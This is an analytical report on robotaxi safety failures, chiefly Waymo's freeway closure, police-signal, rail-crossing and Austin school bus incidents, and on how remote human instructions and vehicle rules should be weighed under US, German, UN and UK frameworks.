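Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that misses the cones needs better perception, but one that detects them and still drives between them to avoid something else has its rules in the wrong order. For example, if traffic ahead brakes suddenly, an empty closed lane may look like a safe way out, even though a road worker could step into it a few seconds later.

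The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo first filed the report with NHTSA on 17 June, promising software improvements and new operating procedures in general terms. It gave details in an amended version on 2 July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

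Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and public freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### Closed lanes again in November

Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The best-known case came on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

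On 11 November the California DMV restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard". The restriction became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused all its freeway service, which covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars still use surface streets, and it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

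The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). On 30 November, Rivers reported that the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways.

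The November recall concerns closed lanes, a wider category than the construction zones in the spring recall, and one that could include a lane police have closed after a crash. So it is unclear whether the June software didn't work as intended or the cars encountered closures it didn't cover. The DMV described a recurring problem that earlier corrections had not fixed. The three cars on US 101 support that view, because they entered an active work zone, which the June update was supposed to prevent.

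Waymo reported 13 entries over about five weeks in spring and 11 incidents over about six weeks in autumn. Without the number of freeway miles its cars drove in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the incident rate rose or fell after the update.

Many of the episodes came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November, although Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. If the company detects that one car has entered a closure, staff can direct the rest of the fleet away from that stretch of road, much as they would for an emergency exclusion zone. This only works if the other cars are far enough behind.

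### When police direct the traffic

The police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in California, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, according to Rivers, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

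A traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights on to slow traffic, has no sign, cone or painted line. A general rule against passing slow vehicles would leave a self-driving car stuck behind every tractor, so the software needs a specific rule for traffic breaks and has to recognise when one is happening. But the lack of such a rule probably wouldn't fully explain a car overtaking the patrol car on the shoulder, because it shouldn't overtake there in ordinary traffic either.

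The June update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can run a traffic break anywhere on a freeway. If the software found no sign of construction on Interstate 280, the improvement may never have taken effect.

The second November recall concerns Waymo cars that stop for an officer's hand signal but may not stay stopped, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the regulator's notice. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

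Such a failure could come from a rule with no memory. Suppose the software uses this formula, where *signal* means that an officer is visibly telling the car to stop:

G (signal → stopped)

When a bus passes between the car and the officer, *signal* becomes false and the formula no longer requires the car to wait. A better rule applies from the moment the officer stops the car:

stopped U released

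The car must now stay where it is until the officer waves it on, and a passing bus doesn't count as a release. But if the officer leaves once the traffic lights are working again, the car will wait forever. So the rule needs a second kind of release, such as a working green light with no officer in view for some time, or confirmation from a remote assistant. It is unclear from the public descriptions of the recall whether Waymo's old software had this flaw.

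### Who counts as an officer?

The car also has to decide whom to obey. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that emergency crews, road workers and traffic guards can all direct traffic. Human drivers recognise them by their uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades. Software that looks only for police uniforms may ignore a road worker in a reflective vest, but accepting any reflective vest as proof of authority would let anyone wearing one direct the car.

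Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who isn't an officer waves it through a red light. One reasonable approach is to require more certainty before going than before stopping. Suppose that wrongly entering the intersection is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting. If p is the probability that a signal to go is genuine, the car should go only if:

100 × (1 − p) < p

This is true when p is above about 99%. At 95%, the car should wait and look for more evidence, such as a second gesture or other drivers moving off.

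Someone who wants to rob or harass a passenger could exploit a car that stops for everyone. The passenger therefore needs a quick way to reach remote staff, and the staff need some way to judge whether the person outside has any authority.

Even a genuine officer's signals can be hard for a car to interpret. Tandon and colleagues cite research in which vision-language models struggled to interpret a pedestrian's moving gestures in context. Officers also sometimes halt a car in the middle of an intersection or wave it into a lane it would not normally use, and the car's usual assumptions about lanes and priority can then make the wrong interpretation more likely.

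### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and the car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again.

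Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts because it gets the car out of traffic. But the software had misidentified what happened, so it carried out a response meant for a different event. Stopping in the lane is usually a less desirable minimal risk condition than pulling over, but here it would have been much safer.

Most of the avoidable harm came from the car moving again after its sudden stop. Tandon and colleagues record in their table of incidents that the car dragged the pedestrian, but in their text they wrongly write that the stop "caused more harm". A developer who blamed the stop might make cars drive away sooner after a crash, which would be dangerous.

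A simple rule could require the car to stay still after any impact that might involve a person, until someone has checked underneath. The rule would need to cover uncertain cases because the Cruise software did not correctly identify what had happened. More cars would then stand in traffic after minor bumps, waiting for someone to inspect them. That seems worth accepting on most city streets, but the rule would need an exception for places where staying put could be fatal.

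### The San Diego railway crossing

A railway crossing is one situation that defeats fixed rules and automatic stops. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo car became stuck on trolley tracks near a station in central San Diego. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to get off the tracks. The car damaged the gate, but there were no reports of a train hitting it.

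These details come from The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an incident-register entry that relies on three press reports and cites no official document. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, a report by the public broadcaster KPBS, provides some local confirmation, mentioning an incident at a San Diego trolley station after which transport officials called for more local control over driverless vehicles. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, also mentions a video of the car on the tracks. It is unclear why the car stopped there, how close a train came, and whether a remote assistant was involved in the decision to reverse.

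A flat ban on driving through a lowered gate would have left the car on the tracks unless it could drive out forwards. The ban makes sense for a car approaching the crossing, because it keeps the car away from the train, but it traps a car that is already between the gates. A ranked rulebook would handle this easily if it put avoiding a train above avoiding damage to a gate.

Writing an exception is difficult. If the rule allowed a car to break a gate whenever it was "on the crossing", the software would have to determine exactly where the crossing began. The car would also have to check that nobody was behind the gate before reversing into it. Although breaking a gate is much less serious than losing a car full of passengers, a car that wrongly detected an approaching train could break one unnecessarily.

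In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after 16 minor collisions between 2022 and 2024 with obstacles that included gates and chains, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. To prevent such collisions, the software could treat gates as solid objects. This works well at the entrance to a car park, but if the software always does it, the car will find no way out of a closed railway crossing.

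A better approach would be to keep the car from stopping on the tracks at all. The software could forbid it to enter a crossing unless there is enough free road on the far side. A car five metres long needs at least five metres beyond the danger area, plus a margin in case the vehicle ahead rolls back. This rule would leave fewer cases for the exception to cover, though it can't cover a car that breaks down halfway across.

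The automatic stop needs a similar restriction, because stopping in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition even on a railway crossing.

### A list of harmful stops

Tandon and colleagues compiled 11 entries on harmful stops and other failures to cooperate with people on the road. They labelled each as a failure of perception, planning or control, and gave seven entries two labels. Counting the labels gives:

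| Label | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | Driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires |
| Planning | 6 | In severe weather in Austin, cars pulled over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp area |
| Control | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in the traffic lanes of a San Francisco neighbourhood |

These counts can't show which failure is most common because the researchers chose cases from news reports, city documents and hearings instead of sampling from all the stops that driverless cars make. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing in the California State Assembly in April 2024. One involves a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine, and others involve cars that drove on when they should have stopped.

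Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They write that they aimed for a representative sample, but they could not have obtained one from incidents that happened to attract attention, because a stop that blocks an ambulance is more likely to make the news than one that holds up three cars for a minute.

The labels are also uncertain. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car for having no headlights on at night. The car moved forward when the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. The researchers label this a control failure, but the steering and brakes may have correctly carried out the planning software's commands. Without the car's records, an outsider can describe what it did but often can't tell which part of the software was responsible.

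The list is more useful for showing how a stationary car can cause harm. In the Austin storm, the stopped cars limited how far ahead other drivers could see. San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. Others got in the way of emergency crews, as one did after the Austin shooting. The San Francisco power cut caused the same trouble as the ten robotaxis in the table, but on a far larger scale.

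*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but often create new problems, including disruption to emergency crews. A software team that measures success only by collisions could easily overlook these problems.

### What live closure data could fix

The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange is an initiative to publish closures and detours in a form that software can read. A car that gets this information doesn't have to infer a lane closure from cones alone, and it has more time to respond. At 65 mph, a car that first detects the cones from 150 metres away reaches them in about five seconds. A warning from the data feed two kilometres ahead gives it more than a minute to change lane or leave the freeway.

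Data of this kind would probably have helped most in Phoenix, where crews had planned the closures. Waymo already listed better identification of planned closures among its changes after the spring incidents. The data may also have helped on US 101, if it included the closure and the cars had missed it. It would not have helped on Interstate 280, because police start a traffic break when they need one.

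Coverage is a serious limit because, as Tandon and colleagues note, the exchange depends on local transport authorities to supply the data. Even a district that takes part can publish the wrong times if a crew starts early or finishes late. The safest arrangement is to let the feed close a lane but never open one. If the car detects cones across a lane that the feed lists as open, it should treat the lane as closed. If the feed lists a closure that has ended, the car makes an unnecessary detour.

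### What better gesture recognition could fix

Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that correctly classified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to do so. The delay is manageable in a city, since a car at 30 mph travels about eight metres in that time. The errors are more worrying, because a fleet that met 1,000 such gestures a day would misread about 30 of them at this accuracy.

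Real streets would probably be harder for gesture-recognition systems than the tests, which used controlled conditions and a standard set of gestures. It is unclear how well the systems cope with smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer. More accurate recognition might not have prevented the collision behind Waymo's hand-signal recall, because the car had followed the officer's directions before it lost sight of the officer.

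Tandon and colleagues recommend that the perception software report two levels of confidence, one for what a gesture means and one for whether the person has the authority to make it. This is a good idea because the software may detect with high confidence that a man in a T-shirt is waving the car forward, but be unable to identify him. The planner could then respond differently to an unclear signal from a police officer and a clear signal from a stranger.

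### What to do in an unfamiliar situation

Fixed rules and automatic stops deal with situations that engineers already know about. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expanded, its cars kept meeting new situations they had no script for. Adding a rule after each incident helps with similar cases, but a rule about cones doesn't cover a patrol car zigzagging across a freeway.

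A more general rule could make the car slow down, stop overtaking and stay behind the traffic ahead when it detects signs that people have changed the usual traffic arrangements, such as flashing lights, cones or someone standing in the road. Hogan describes doing much the same on first encountering a traffic break, without knowing what it was. On Interstate 280, this rule would have kept the Waymo car behind the patrol cars even if its software could not recognise a traffic break.

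Under the rule, the car could follow another driver into the closure. A fleet that became cautious at every flashing light would slow down a lot of traffic, and many of its cars might request remote help at once. Engineers would have to test how often the signs appeared when nothing was wrong, and that rate would probably differ between a freeway and a city centre full of delivery vans with their hazard lights on.

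Remote staff can do little to help a car that is already among construction workers at 65 mph, because it travels about 145 metres during a five-second exchange. The June software slowed a car that might be in a construction zone, so the car travelled less far during the exchange and the staff had more time to act.

Keeping self-driving cars off freeways is the most reliable way to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, because it doesn't depend on the software recognising anything at the roadside. But it makes many trips slower, and it doesn't help a robotaxi at a city intersection when a passing bus blocks its view of the officer who has just told it to wait.

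## When a person's instruction and the vehicle's rules conflict, which should prevail?

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, because of a remote agent's one-word answer. A person should always be able to make a self-driving vehicle more cautious, but the Austin case suggests that one person alone shouldn't be able to override a safety rule.

### The Austin school bus

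The bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The NTSB's preliminary findings describe what happened next:

1. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody aboard, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
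3. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the query "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, using the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. The agent replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Four drivers had passed the bus illegally by the time the agent answered. The agent may have inferred from this that the signals were off, but the NTSB has not explained why the agent got the answer wrong.

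The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the board's findings, because the board has not determined a cause. The article reports that Waymo is running tests with the school district to better understand the buses' lighting patterns, so the software may also have had trouble recognising the signals.

The board has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety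 regulator also began reviewing whether, after Waymo's recall, its cars still slowed or stopped for school buses and then passed them. It is unclear how many of those cases involved a remote agent.

### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". In its letter to Markey, Waymo described software that rejects unsafe "path suggestions".

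A car's sensors can show that a path is blocked, but the Austin agent supplied a fact that the car had requested, not a path. The car probably asked because its own reading was uncertain, so it could reject the answer only by giving that reading more weight than the agent's.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reading has to be. Suppose agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. If the car's own estimate is a 60% chance that the signals are on, the odds after the agent replies "No" are:

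(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.031, or a chance of about 3%

The same calculation gives these results for other starting estimates:

| Car's own estimate that the signals are on | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

If the software picks the more likely answer, a single "No" outweighs even a 95% reading, and the car drives on. But wrongly going is much worse than wrongly waiting, as with a stranger waving the car through a red light. If the car again has to be about 99% sure before it goes, one "No" isn't enough to let it go in any row of the table.

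A second "No" is enough in the first two rows, as long as the two agents make their mistakes independently. If both use the same blurred video, they may miss the same lights.

### Three positions on who decides

Most of the companies hold that the vehicle may always refuse a person's instruction. Their best argument is that the vehicle's sensors are up to date when it moves, while a remote agent's answer may already be several seconds old. Being able to refuse also gives some protection against a tired agent or an intruder. The weakness is that the software may be wrong, and then nobody can correct it remotely.

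Another position is that the person's instruction should prevail. Germany takes this position for cars with a driver. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the country's road traffic act as amended in May 2026, requires that the driver be able to override or switch off the automation at any time. UN Regulation No. 157 is less absolute, since it lets a car suppress the driver's input in some emergencies.

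The best argument for letting the person's instruction prevail is that people can recognise situations that software misreads, and can answer for their decisions afterwards. After a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer drove a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way, and the ambulance service's spokesperson credited the officer with resolving the problem quickly (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). But that officer was at the scene and at the wheel, and the argument is weaker for a remote agent relying on a video feed.

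Under the remaining position, a person may stop or slow the vehicle at any time but needs more proof to make it do something its rules forbid. Germany's rules for driverless vehicles come close to this, and California's requirement that remote staff be able to order a stop is consistent with it. The argument is that wrongly allowing a forbidden manoeuvre can kill someone, whereas stopping or slowing unnecessarily usually only causes a delay. This position is harder to defend when stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

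### Testing them on three situations

| Situation | The vehicle may always refuse | The person has the last word | Caution is easy, permission needs proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wrongly reports that a school bus's signals are off | The car passes the bus, unless its own reading is strong enough to outweigh the agent's | The car passes the bus | The car waits for a second confirmation |
| A police officer waves the car through a red light | The car may stay put if it doesn't recognise the officer | The car goes, but might also go for an impostor | The car goes once it has good evidence that the officer is genuine and the way is clear |
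| The car has stopped on railway tracks between lowered gates | The car may stay there if its software treats the gates as solid | The car leaves if someone gives the right order in time | The car leaves, as long as "caution" means getting clear of the tracks |

For the school bus, requiring more proof is clearly the best choice. If the signals are off, the car loses a little time while a second person checks, and if they are on, the car stays where the law requires.

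Traffic law generally puts an officer's directions above the signals, so a car that follows a genuine officer's direction through a red light isn't breaking a rule. The dispute is again about a fact, here whether the person is an officer. A remote agent can help to confirm this but has no authority to overrule an officer. If the agent thinks the way is blocked and the officer is waving the car on, the car should wait while the agent speaks to the officer through the voice link. The officer may know that the cross traffic has stopped, or may not have noticed a cyclist.

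When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, it should do so as soon as it reaches a safe place. If a nervous passenger presses the stop button while the car is crossing railway tracks, for example, stopping at once could leave it in the path of a train. The car should clear the tracks first and then stop.

There may also be no time to consult an agent. US crossing signals typically give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives, and an agent could use up much of that just working out where the car is. The car therefore needs advance permission to leave the tracks by itself, even if it has to drive through a gate arm.

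A remote agent's instruction alone should not allow a car that is still approaching the tracks to pass lowered gates. According to Talk1370, the NTSB is looking into a report that vehicles drove past lowered crossing arms in Austin.

### Germany's technical supervisor

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes Germany's 2021 law as the first national framework for level 4 vehicles. The law requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the autonomous driving function or approve certain manoeuvres. The supervisor is on call and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle's registered keeper must take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021).

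Suppose a van has broken down beside a solid line, and a driverless shuttle can get past only by crossing the line illegally. The law then sets out this procedure:

1. The shuttle brings itself to a minimal risk condition. German law defines this as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor, such as crossing the line, and sends data about the situation.
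3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger road safety, the supervisor must approve it.
4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.
5. The keeper stores a record of the intervention, including when the supervisor approved the manoeuvre and any commands sent to the shuttle.

If the shuttle can't handle a situation alone, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre. The shuttle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, reject it and enter a minimal risk condition.

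Breaking a traffic rule therefore requires both the software and a person, but either can stop the vehicle alone. The supervisor or anyone aboard can switch off the autonomous driving function at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The law calls for it to stop in the safest possible place, so a passenger's request to stop shouldn't leave it on a railway crossing if it can still move.

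The technical supervisor never steers the vehicle. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the starting points for the 2021 law. It also describes technical supervision as being in line with the 1968 Vienna Convention, a treaty originally based on the idea that every moving vehicle has a driver.

The vehicle's stated duty to refuse covers danger to people but not damage to property. A supervisor could therefore tell a car trapped at a crossing to break through a gate arm, provided nobody was behind the arm.

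The German procedure might still have failed in Austin, because it begins when the software finds that driving on would break the law. If the software first asks a person whether the bus's signals are on, and the person wrongly answers "No", the software has no violation to report. To prevent this, the vehicle would have to treat a possible violation as a real one. It would then propose driving past the bus, and the supervisor would have to judge whether that was safe.

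### The UN rules and Britain's Act

The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 come in two parallel sets. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that share a system of vehicle approval. It will probably take effect in January 2027. Under the treaty procedure (United Nations, 2026), it will not bind a country that gives notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it when it takes effect.

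The other set is a global technical regulation, a type of UN rule that countries can write into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its main duties. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also document a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the ADS can safely do all the driving. Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting on their safety.

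S&P Global reports that under the new UN rules, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and vehicles must carry data recorders. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a similar duty to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Duties of this kind set the required result and leave much of the design to the manufacturer. A company whose cars act on answers from remote staff would presumably have to show that the cars remain safe when an answer is wrong. In Austin, a competent driver who could see the stop arms would have remained stopped even if a passenger had insisted the signals were off.

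Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but much of the scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A robotaxi that depended on a remote person watching it, ready to brake, would not qualify.

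The Act distinguishes between journeys with and without a "user-in-charge", a person aboard who is in a position to drive. That person must respond to a transition demand. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. In a case like Austin, a licensed company would therefore be responsible for dealing with the problem, regardless of which agent answered.

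### When outsiders ask a fleet to stop

People outside the company may also want to make a whole fleet more cautious. In late 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children travelled to and from school. Talk1370 reports that Waymo refused.

Koopman suggests that people outside a company should perhaps have a say in such decisions, and lists less drastic measures Waymo could have taken, such as using safety drivers or avoiding the buses with online tracking data. For repeated violations, Koopman proposes something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence, which would eventually force a fleet to stop or exclude the situation from its operational design domain.

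Waymo could reply that taking its cars off the road would also lead to deaths, since it reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas. That is a fair objection to a citywide suspension, but a much weaker one to keeping the cars away from streets where a bus is loading, which would affect few trips. A school district probably shouldn't be able to stop a fleet on its own authority, but a regulator should be able to impose a narrow restriction quickly while the company fixes the software.

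### Design choices that could prevent a repeat

| Design choice | Could it have kept the car waiting in Austin? | Evidence from Austin and the companies |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed manoeuvre instead of a factual question | Possibly | Austin shows that a factual question can fail, but not that a proposal works better |
| A second reviewer | Probably, if the reviewer judged independently | None; the case rests on calculations like the one above |
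| Permission that expires | No, because the stop arms stayed out | One company describes a control of this kind, without results |
| Identity checks | No, unless the agent was an impostor | Companies describe their checks, without results |
| Logging | No | Investigators could quote the car's query and the agent's reply |

The Austin query combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent who took the vehicle for an ordinary bus and one who missed the lights would both reply "No". Separate questions would have given the software more to check. For example, if it was confident that the vehicle was a school bus, it could have rejected a "No" to the first question.

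An open question, such as "What is the vehicle ahead doing?", would let the agent mention something the software hadn't accounted for, but the answer would take longer and the software could misinterpret it. A proposed manoeuvre, such as "Drive past this bus?", makes the consequence plain, so it is harder to answer carelessly than a question about signals, especially if the car also describes the situation, as Motional's cars do. However, an agent who has approved hundreds of sensible plans may approve a bad one out of habit.

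A second reviewer should answer without knowing what the first agent said, preferably using a different camera view. Waymo's supervisors support agents in real time and check a sample of their work afterwards, which is useful but isn't a second approval before the car moves. Double-checking every request would need many more staff, so a company could limit it to the few rules where a wrong answer might kill someone, such as those on school buses and lowered railway gates.

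Permission should expire because conditions can change. A bus's signals may be off when the agent looks but on two seconds later, so an approval to pass the bus should lapse after a few seconds, or as soon as the car detects a change. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, according to its letter to Markey.

Identity checks deal with a different danger, an outsider who sends the car false advice. Tesla and Waymo require their remote staff to log in with a physical security device. Waymo also limits each agent's account to the tasks the agent has qualified for. These measures make an intrusion harder, but an authorised agent can still make a mistake.

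Logs help people find mistakes afterwards. Aurora links each recorded session to the agent's user ID, and May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout their shifts. The German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data on both commands and connection delays. The delay data would help an investigator tell whether an agent had been looking at a delayed image.

Companies also influence agents' answers by how they judge their work. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Measuring speed could encourage an agent to guess when the video is unclear. When an answer could lift a safety rule, the agent should be able to say "I can't tell", and the car should then stay where it is.

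## How can anyone tell whether overrides and prohibitions work?

Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how well most overrides and prohibitions work. Outsiders would need to know both how often vehicles encounter a situation, such as a stopped school bus, and how often they handle it wrongly. Waymo publishes enough data to show that its cars crash much less often than human drivers, but not enough to show how reliably the cars stop for school buses.

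### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | Whether the whole system, including its remote staff, does less harm than human drivers | Which rule or person prevented a crash |
| Traffic violations | That a car broke a particular rule | The failure rate, unless someone also counts the times the car obeyed |
| Disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control | Where the software needed a driver during testing | How a car copes with nobody at the wheel |
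| Assistance requests | How much a fleet depends on remote staff | Whether the answers were right |
| Response times | Whether help arrives soon enough | Whether the help is any good |
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of variations on a scene | Problems that the simulator leaves out |
| Staged tests | How a real car and real people handle a known situation | Rare failures, because there are too few runs |

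Some of these figures can improve while safety gets worse. A company can reduce disengagements by testing on easier roads, or reduce assistance requests by making its software more confident. If the Waymo car in Austin had passed the school bus in January without requesting assistance, its assistance record would have looked better.

Violation counts depend on which violations people notice and which rules they enforce. Of the 83 tickets Waymo received in Austin, 64 came from one parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). The total is therefore a poor guide to how dangerously the cars drive.

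### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its cars' record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge the driving that led to Waymo's freeway recalls.

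The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept the 22% that a "reasonable person" might have reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

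| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| IIHS | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The IIHS study relies on subjective judgements about which crashes to keep, and on Waymo's own mileage figures. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody aboard to be injured, which lowers the injury rate. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on just two crashes.

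Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Three methods have now produced the same result, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less on ordinary streets. Its competitors can't be compared in this way because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

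### How a fleet can crash less and still keep failing

Illegal passes that don't cause a collision don't raise the crash rate, and even one more serious crash might barely change it. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo had about three. If one of its cars had also seriously injured a child at a bus stop, the total would have been about four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

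The crash rate still matters to the overall judgement. Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also set an upper bound on the total harm that failures can have caused so far. But Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A good crash record also doesn't justify leaving a known fault unrepaired.

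### The school bus recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault behind the school bus recall to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software incorrectly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

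Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo installed corrected software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, with the update already installed in them as the remedy.

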